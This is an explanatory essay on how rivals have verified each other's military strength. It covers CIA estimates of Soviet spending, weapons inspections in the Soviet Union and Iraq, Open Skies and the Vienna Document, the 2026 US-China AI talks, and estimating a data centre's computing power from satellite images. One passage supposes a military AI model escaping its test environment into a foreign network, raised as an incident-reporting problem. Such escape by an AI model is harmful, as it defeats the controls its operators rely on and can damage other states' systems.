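In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that Soviet defence spending that year would be 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the published budget. This confirmed that the old official figures were false, but did not establish the true cost. Because the state set the prices of steel, labour and tanks, even an honest record of the defence ministry's spending might not show how much the economy gave up. Noren finds that statements by Soviet leaders after 1985 fit the CIA's estimates of the trend quite well. This supports the CIA's finding of a slowdown in spending growth more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of defence's share of the economy.

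Critics attacked the CIA from both sides. William Lee, in *Understanding the Soviet Military Threat*, and Steven Rosefielde, in *False Science*, accused it of underestimating the Soviet effort. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it had exaggerated Soviet strength and led the United States to overspend on defence. Firth and Noren (1998), in *Soviet defense spending*, argue instead that American spending would have been much higher without the CIA's figures, because the main alternatives showed Soviet spending growing by more than 10 percent a year. Both men had worked on the estimates, and nobody can test what Congress would have done without them, but the CIA did report the slowdown at a politically awkward time. Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, observed that the agency's reluctance to disclose its sources and methods made the argument harder to settle.

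In the late 1980s the House Intelligence Committee asked for an outside review of the CIA's work on the Soviet economy. The review committee, led by the economist James Millar, found most of the agency's reports on Soviet growth and economic development accurate and timely. It was much more critical of the estimates of defence spending and the defence burden, which it said rested on slender data and questionable methods. It also called the dollar figures misleading and the averages of dollar and ruble figures meaningless.

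From the 1960s the United States counted deployed Soviet missiles well, because satellites could photograph the same silos repeatedly, which let analysts correct earlier mistakes. This method did not work for weapons programmes inside ordinary-looking laboratories, such as the Soviet biological one.

Estimates of cost, burden and quality were much less reliable. An analyst could photograph a tank but had to find or guess its ruble price, and in a planned economy even the real price might not reflect the resources used to build the tank. To calculate the burden on the economy, the analyst had to divide uncertain costs by an uncertain estimate of the economy's size. Quality depended on things analysts usually couldn't see, such as how often engines broke down or how well crews had trained. Anyone who estimates a rival's AI strength by counting its chips will have the same difficulty judging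 what those chips can do for its army.

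## How did the Soviet Union and Iraq hide weapons programs from inspectors?

Satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but they could not show whether a laboratory was making vaccines or weapons. American and British experts therefore visited Soviet laboratories in January 1991, and United Nations inspectors entered Iraq a few months later with a similar task. The Soviet Union was running a large illegal programme, which the visitors could recognise but not quite prove. Iraq also hid weapons at first, but it then destroyed them and could not prove their destruction.

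### A treaty without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, so they were already planning to break the treaty when they signed it.

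Much of the new work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government set up in 1973 and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical agency. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes a network of more than forty sites. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health had weapons facilities too. Leitenberg adds that at least seven or eight plants existed to provide production capacity in a crisis. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. This capacity was idle in peacetime, so an inspector who searched one of these plants for weapons then might have found none.

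After November 1969, American officials gave Moscow a reason for suspicion by using a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. The CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped that year. Soviet intelligence never worked out where the supposed programme was. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that the lie did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

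In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. People can catch anthrax from infected meat, so foreigners who could not visit the city could not easily disprove this. Western governments were alarmed but organised no joint response. They collected more intelligence over the next decade, but it took a defector to make their leaders act.

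### What the visitors saw

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about its biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. He agreed to let the two countries visit Biopreparat, but David Kelly (2002), a British weapons inspector, recounts in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the long negotiations over the terms gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

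In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials used quarantine rules as an excuse to keep them out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's own institute, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural projects and that milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors could tell these stories were false because Pasechnik had described the real work, but they could not examine documents and had to argue over taking samples.

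A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw derelict storage bunkers and partly dismantled equipment from the programme that had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Still, inspectors who distrust their host can interpret any abandoned equipment as a capability kept in reserve.

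Alibek took part in these exchanges on the Soviet side. After defecting to the United States in 1992, he confirmed that the Soviets had deceived their visitors.

### How the trilateral process stalled

Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement allowing visits to any non-military biological site at short notice, provided that visitors respected commercial secrets. The three governments still had to agree on procedures for military sites.

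Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. When the inquiry met in November 1992, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, but the observers were not satisfied.

American and British teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk in October 1993 and January 1994. Some sites shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. The Russians defined each site by its legal boundary, so the visitors had to give up one of their four visits if they wanted to see a building next door. Still, at three of the sites they found signs of military work since 1975, including hardened buildings for large-scale production, space for filling weapons, and safety systems far stricter than the current work required.

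Kelly thinks the visits confirmed that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty after 1975, although they produced no "smoking gun". The visits could not establish whether Russia had stopped, because equipment from the 1980s showed only what a building was used for then, and the military laboratories where work might have been continuing stayed closed.

The visits also caused trouble in the West. In February 1994 Russian inspectors went to two American sites owned by Pfizer, a drug company that had nothing to do with weapons. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. According to Kelly, the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

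At meetings in 1994, the United States and Britain gave Russia confidential accounts of their former weapons programmes. Russia's own account fell well short of what they expected. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the Americans never answered. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that Russian officials have since resumed claiming that the programme was purely defensive. Most of what outsiders know came from former Biopreparat staff, who lacked the clearances to learn about top-level decisions.

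Western governments learned more about some of the civilian sites by paying to convert them to peaceful work. Leitenberg says this access provided assurance that Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry's facilities had turned to legitimate research and business. Kelly, however, says such projects built some confidence but rarely provided convincing verification. The projects did not reach the closed military laboratories.

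### What inspectors missed and found in Iraq

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites. These inspections, known as safeguards, were meant to confirm that a country was not diverting its civilian nuclear material to weapons. They were much less useful against a separate, undeclared programme. Saddam Hussein responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor by expanding the weapons effort in secret and avoiding foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the Iraqi case based partly on captured recordings, reports that Israel began to hear about the secret uranium work only in 1989. The CIA also missed it, and Pollack, a former CIA analyst, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the agency's technical experts thought Iraq was much further from a bomb than it was.

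Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the others.

According to Braut-Hegghammer's (2023) lecture on the Iraqi records, Iraq's scientists recommended admitting everything because they did not think they could hide such large programmes. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and decided to declare only what foreigners already knew.

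That plan soon began to fail. Inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying nuclear equipment away from a base they had come to examine. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop another team from leaving a building with documents about the nuclear weapons programme. By then Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons, along with most of the records that could have proved it had done so. Iraqi officials later explained they had feared an attack if they admitted to having more weapons.

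The biological programme stayed hidden longer. Early in 1995 UNSCOM used foreign suppliers' records to show that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to the programme, but Kamel warned that this would lead inspectors to reopen every earlier declaration, because Iraq had disguised its biological work in its chemical accounts. In July Iraq's leaders compromised. They admitted to making biological agents but denied having put them into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls this claim ridiculous.

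Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August after a family quarrel. Officials in Baghdad did not know what he would reveal, so they decided to make their own disclosures first. They moved boxes of documents, photographs and computer disks to Kamel's chicken farm, and a security officer hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. Iraq now admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that it had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon after invading Kuwait.

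American officials later cited this episode as evidence that defectors were more useful than inspectors. They were partly right, but a month earlier UNSCOM had forced Iraq to admit to the biological programme by studying trade records. Kamel also told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that this was largely true.

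### Proving that nothing was left

Inspectors checked Iraq's claims by comparing what it had made with what it had used or destroyed. Suppose a country's records show that it made between 9,500 and 10,500 shells, fired between 6,000 and 7,000 in a war, and destroyed between 3,000 and 3,500 in secret. It may have none left, but an inspector with these figures can't rule out that it still has as many as 1,500.

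A search that finds nothing does not necessarily show that a country has no hidden weapons. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a country has them. If inspectors would find them nine times out of ten, an empty search should reduce the analyst's confidence to about 29 percent. But if the analyst thinks the country hides weapons so well that inspectors would find them only one time in ten, the same search should reduce it only to about 78 percent.

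Coe and Vaynman point out that in the years before the war, the lack of direct evidence for new Iraqi programmes did not surprise American analysts, because they already knew that Iraq was skilled at concealment. In October 1991, the CIA had judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, rather than to avoid embarrassment over the past. That conclusion was sensible at the time, but according to Braut-Hegghammer, the agency never seriously reconsidered it, even as Iraq began to cooperate more.

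Each confession therefore made the next one less believable. Western governments took the chicken farm documents as further proof of how much Iraq could hide, although the CIA concluded in 2004 that they had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended in 1995. UNSCOM began investigating the concealment itself and asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

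UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution. Iraq submitted thousands of pages on its past programmes, but officials left out some facts they had declared years earlier because they feared the facts would be read as violations. They also ordered staff not to mention nerve gas in their communications. Iraq had no nerve gas programme, and officials meant the order to avoid trouble, but to outsiders it looked like an attempt to hide evidence. In early 2003 Iraqi officials proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about the weapons they had destroyed in 1991. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, thought some of these could have worked within months, but the United States and its allies invaded in March.

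The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of its 2004 report, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. By 2011, American forces had recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s. If Iraq had sworn in 2002 that it had no chemical shells, it would have been wrong, even though it had no usable arsenal.

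### Why Iraq seemed guilty

One popular explanation is that Saddam kept others guessing to deter Iran. UN inspectors suggested this as early as 1992, and the idea became popular again after the war. Baliga and Sjöström modelled this "deterrence by doubt". *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for this explanation in the captured records, which instead show Iraqi leaders trying to get sanctions lifted.

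*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) gives an explanation that fits those records better. Iraq's leaders expected that disclosing more would make sanctions less likely to be lifted, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. They also had trouble controlling their own officials. Ministers spent hours pleading with staff to cooperate with the inspectors. Some staff ignored them, and a few hid documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Even some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons.

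*Sanctions with Inspectors* places more of the blame on the United States. The Security Council had offered to lift sanctions if Iraq disarmed, but in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said disarmament would not be enough. Saddam told colleagues that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

Coe and Vaynman emphasise Iraq's fear of spying. The security organisation that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved Saddam's palaces or that organisation. The CIA had in fact infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup.

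These explanations probably apply to different years. Fear of spying explains the confrontations over the palaces in the late 1990s well, but it does not explain why Iraq hid nuclear equipment in 1991, when Saddam still hoped to restart the programme. In early 2002, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old declarations in newspapers. Braut-Hegghammer finds that they worried more about exposing former suppliers and breaking non-proliferation rules than about spying, and mentioned military secrecy only for missiles.

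Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and the war would not have happened, if inspections had posed no threat to the regime. The claim about the war depends on why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which stresses the wish to preserve American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, better proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war. President Bush said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go, which makes Coe and Vaynman's conclusion look too confident.

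### Which lessons hold for software

Civilian cover would be easier to maintain for AI than it was for Biopreparat. Visitors to the Soviet sites noticed hardened buildings and safety systems that made no sense for civilian work. A data center that trains a targeting model needs nothing comparable, and its operators can remove the model before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting military AI by examining the weapons that use it, since a drone or a missile battery is harder to present as civilian.

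Defectors would still be valuable, because a large AI programme needs many skilled people who know what it is for. But Pasechnik's information remained useful for years because it concerned buildings and heavy equipment, whereas a defecting AI engineer's accurate description of a laboratory's current models could be out of date within months. The engineer's knowledge of how the laboratory deceived outsiders would probably stay useful for longer.

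The records that helped inspectors most in Iraq belonged to foreign suppliers, so the Iraqi government could not destroy them. Chip makers and electricity companies hold similar records about AI, although a government can pressure domestic companies. A laboratory's own computer logs would be more detailed but easier to falsify, unless an outside party had secured a copy when the laboratory created them.

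A state would find it harder to prove that it no longer had a model's weights than Iraq did to prove that it no longer had shells. Iraq could show inspectors where it had destroyed weapons, and they could dig up and count the fragments. Deleting a file leaves no such remains, and an inspector who watched the deletion could not know whether another copy existed. The owner might not know either, because a government would have at least as much trouble finding every copy of a file as Saddam had finding every document that his scientists had taken home.

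## What have rivals agreed to show each other?

Rivals of roughly equal strength show each other only what they have agreed to in advance, unlike Iraq, which admitted inspectors because it had lost a war. The most detailed agreements of this kind date from the end of the Cold War in Europe. The Open Skies Treaty let states photograph one another's territory from the air. Under the Vienna Document, they exchanged figures about their armies and announced large exercises. Neither agreement limited weapons. They are examples of confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes these as actions to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring.

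### Photographs with both sides aboard

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002, and 34 states eventually joined.

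Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights, which was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. A state could fly no more missions over others than it had to accept itself. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice before arriving and handed over its route at least 24 hours before the flight, which left the host about a day to put things under cover. The host could ask for changes for flight safety, but it could not close an area because it was secret.

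The treaty allowed cameras that could distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. The limits for infrared sensors and radar were 50 centimetres and 3 metres. Members enforced these limits by setting minimum altitudes. A camera that can distinguish objects 15 centimetres apart at an altitude of 1,000 metres can distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart at 2,000 metres, so an aircraft carrying it had to stay above 2,000 metres. Before a state could use an aircraft, experts from any other member could examine it and check its sensors over test targets. Officials from the host country flew on every mission, and the host could insist on supplying the aircraft. Both sides received copies of the pictures, and any other member could buy copies.

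U.S. satellites took better pictures than the Open Skies flights, but the United States was reluctant to publish satellite pictures, and many of its allies had no such satellites. Russia had helped design the process that produced the Open Skies pictures, so it could not easily call them forgeries. Countries could also use the flights to show political support. In December 2018, after Russia fired on and seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States flew an extra mission over Ukraine at Kyiv's request, with observers from five allies aboard.

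By the time the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, members had flown more than 1,500 missions. Nearly 200 were American flights over Russia, and about 70 were Russian flights over the United States.

Most disputes were about places where the host had something to protect or a political point to make. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States later responded with its own restrictions, including a limit on flights over Hawaii. The treaty barred flights within 10 kilometres of the border of any non-member state, and Russia applied this rule to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway parts of Georgia that it recognised as independent. Georgia then refused Russian flights. The quarrel prevented members from agreeing on quotas for 2018, and almost all flights stopped that year.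 In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, an activity the treaty was meant to expose.

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, citing these violations. It also said that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to choose targets in American and European infrastructure, a version of the transparency-security trade-off. That complaint was weaker than the first, because commercial satellites were by then selling pictures that were about as sharp. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures to the United States, did not get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the others, but most of them are allies and have little reason to photograph one another.

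### Exercises just below the threshold

The Vienna Document dates from 1990, and its current version from 2011. It is a political commitment among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It covers Europe as far east as the Urals, as well as Central Asia, but not the United States or Siberia. Each December, members are supposed to tell one another where their units are, how many people serve in them and what major weapons they have. They must also announce large exercises 42 days ahead, and invite observers to the largest.

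| Forces in one exercise | Must announce at | Must invite observers at |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops landing by sea, parachute or helicopter | 3,000 | 3,500 |

A state that doubts what it has been told can request an inspection. Four inspectors then have 48 hours to look around a specified area, though the host can keep them out of sensitive points. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, so other members often used up Russia's quota early in the year.

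The thresholds apply to troops exercising together under a single command. An army has to invite observers if it exercises 14,000 troops under one command, but it does not have to announce the activity if it splits them into two groups of 7,000 under separate commands. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just under the threshold for observers. Western estimates, which included related activity elsewhere in Russia, ranged from about 40,000 to 70,000 or more. In 2021 Belarus declared 12,800 troops on its territory, while the Russian defence ministry said up to 200,000 people were taking part in the whole exercise.

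States do not have to give advance notice of an exercise that comes as a surprise to the troops involved. This exemption lets commanders test readiness, but an army preparing an attack can also use it. Russia announced a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in February 2014, while its forces were seizing Crimea.

### Ukraine asks for an explanation

The Vienna Document also has a procedure for unusual military activity. A worried state can ask for an explanation, which the other state must give within 48 hours, and can then call a meeting. Ukraine invoked this procedure on 11 February 2022, as Russian forces gathered around the country. Russia didn't answer or attend the meeting that Ukraine then called. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus similar questions about its territory, where Russian troops were exercising. Belarus replied, but its answer didn't reassure them. On 18 February,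 six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador to the OSCE told another meeting that Russia had probably massed between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 at the end of January.

The procedure did not prevent the war, and could not have done so once Russia had decided to attack. Russia's silence was still some evidence of danger, because a government holding an ordinary exercise could easily have explained itself. But Western governments already knew about the build-up from satellites and other intelligence, and disagreed about its purpose. American and British officials expected an invasion, while many in France, Germany and Ukraine thought Russia was more likely to be applying pressure.

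They also overestimated the Russian army. American officials warned that Kyiv might fall within days, but Russia never captured it. The estimate of troop numbers was much more accurate than the estimate of what those troops could do. Aerial photographs and data exchanges can show where forces are, how many there are and whether they are behaving unusually, but they provide little evidence of whether the trucks work, whether officers tell their superiors the truth or what the president intends to order.

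Members have not agreed on a new version of the Vienna Document since 2011. The 2011 version still formally applies, but Russia stopped taking part in the annual data exchange after it invaded Ukraine, and inspections between Russia and NATO members have ended. Host states still follow some of the document's practices when they find them useful. Belarus invited foreign officers, including Americans, to watch part of the Zapad exercise in September 2025. They saw what Belarus chose to show them, so the visit was closer to a unilateral display than an inspection.

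### A telephone line for AI

China belongs to neither regime, and its agreements with the United States on AI are much more limited. In September 2026 their officials discussed AI as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round of the dialogue was planned for November.

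*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel in a military emergency, since nobody has said whether the channel will connect soldiers, diplomats or technical staff.

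The public statements also do not define a reportable incident or explain what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. In October, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian identified much the same gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the November talks should cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

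That last item would make the channel more like the Vienna Document, which sets a deadline for answering questions. When Russia ignored Ukraine's question in 2022, the deadline made it clear to everyone that Russia had broken its commitment. No published rule today requires a government to say anything about an AI incident.

An honest report could also harm the state that makes it. Suppose a military model escapes its test environment and enters a foreign network. The owner might want to tell its rival that this was an accident, but doing so would reveal that it has a model capable of the intrusion. Because the channel could disclose some information about capability without being designed to, governments would have a reason to use it sparingly, most likely for incidents the other side will notice anyway.

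It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. A week later, a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

### Keeping a human involved

The day after that meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This went further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in the same interview, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of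 "major" military actions and operations. An air-defence system that shot down a single drone without human involvement would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second.

Trump was vaguer, telling NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum safeguards for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. By late November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and no verification procedure has been made public.

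Such a procedure would be hard to write. If a program proposes a target every 20 seconds and an officer approves each one, a human is involved, but hardly in the way most people would want. An inspector could watch officers make decisions during an exercise, and the next day the army could change a software setting so that the weapon no longer needed their approval. The understanding still has some value as a statement of what both governments consider dangerous, but a rival cannot use it to work out how either army's weapons operate.

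### What else they could exchange

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification. They would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, but they could make the rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She sees some basis for this because both governments, though competing hard over AI, fear what it could do in a nuclear crisis. A Chinese position paper from 2021 listed strategic miscalculation among the dangers of military AI. Lonergan adds that Beijing views AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so the two governments may mean quite different events by an "AI incident".

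A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least a day before test-launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to give the date and the launch and impact areas. A state could likewise announce a drone swarm test near a rival's forces so that the rival did not mistake it for an attack. The rival could use radar to confirm that the test took place where and when the state had announced. Notification works best for AI that moves something in the physical world, because a rival would not see an unannounced test of planning software inside a data center.

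CNAS mentions the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet captains followed rules to avoid dangerous encounters. Similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft could be useful in places such as the South China Sea, because commanders cannot anticipate every situation in which a machine will act on its programming alone. Each side could check whether the other was following the rules by watching how its machines behaved in ordinary encounters, though this would not show how they would fight.

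Armies could also exchange doctrine, their official guidance on how to fight, including which decisions officers may leave to a machine. A government could publish a false doctrine, but it would then have to train its officers in a different one and keep the difference secret.

Exchanges about testing may come sooner. The two governments plan to share best practices for evaluating advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, and Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. For armed forces, the argument is that fear of falling behind can lead each side to cut its testing short. Each would have less reason to hurry if it knew that the other had demanding tests and took them seriously. Sharing methods would not reveal either side's scores, so it would do more to improve safety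 than to verify capabilities.

### Would Beijing take advantage?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any agreement to limit AI. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce such limits at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored them, and that China wants limits because it is behind and would benefit if the leader slowed down. They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, partly because a model's civilian and military uses look alike to an inspector. (An AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this last point.)

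The argument is mainly against arms control, and much of it does not apply to confidence-building measures. A channel for communicating about incidents does not slow American AI development, so China cannot gain a lead by ignoring it. At worst, Beijing could stay silent or send false reassurances, which would leave Washington little worse off than if it had no channel, as long as it kept up its own monitoring.

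Their other historical argument is more relevant. Under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared nuclear technology for civilian use, and some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Exchanges about evaluation could have a similar effect, because developers can also use a good test to find out what their model does badly and whether a change has improved it. A method for checking that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks reveals less than one for measuring how well it carries them out. The second method would be far more useful for judging a rival's strength, so neither government is likely to offer it first.

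## What do chips, power and factories reveal about a rival's strength?

A government that cannot test its rival's models can still study the data centers that run them. An analyst can estimate how much power a data center supplies to its computers, infer how many chips that power would run, and multiply the chips' total speed by their running time to get the total computation. The analyst then has to guess how capable a model that computation would produce, and what the model would do for an army. The early estimates are more reliable than the later ones, as they were when the CIA converted counts of Soviet tanks into rubles and then into a share of the Soviet economy.

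### From cooling fans to chips

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment, which satellites can usually photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses these pictures to estimate roughly how much power the computers can use. Its analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. But when the analysts treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about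 80 percent of the time.

Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a data center, so analysts usually infer their type from what the owner could have bought at the time. A wrong guess can greatly distort an estimate of computing capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 170 megawatts for its computers. That is 18 percent of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives for Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips do less work per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate its computing capacity at about two and a half times Epoch AI's figure.

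An owner can also replace the chips without changing the building much. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's computing capacity should grow about 4.5 times by late 2028, while its power grows by only two-thirds.

Analysts first have to find the site. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program that identified every data center above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images and missed every one below that. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a standard unit. A site a tenth that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner is hiding it.

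Public announcements help, but they need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with companies' announcements and finds inconsistencies.

### From megawatts to a training run

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips have the combined peak speed of 81,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's measure, an H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the site can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰. The analysts took streaks of colour that moving fans left in the images, and in one case cars parked outside, as signs that the buildings were operating.

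Chips do not reach their peak speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The total computation in a training run is therefore

peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run in seconds

The power range in this table uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The share of peak speed and the length of the run are illustrative assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
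|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 121 MW | 170 MW | 238 MW |
| Peak speed (operations per second) | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Length of run | 50 days | 100 days | 150 days |
| Total computation (operations) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The high figure is about twelve times the low one. If the analyst is right about the chips, the likely range is narrower, because the other errors probably would not all point in the same direction. The low end deserves some extra weight because Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and unstable.

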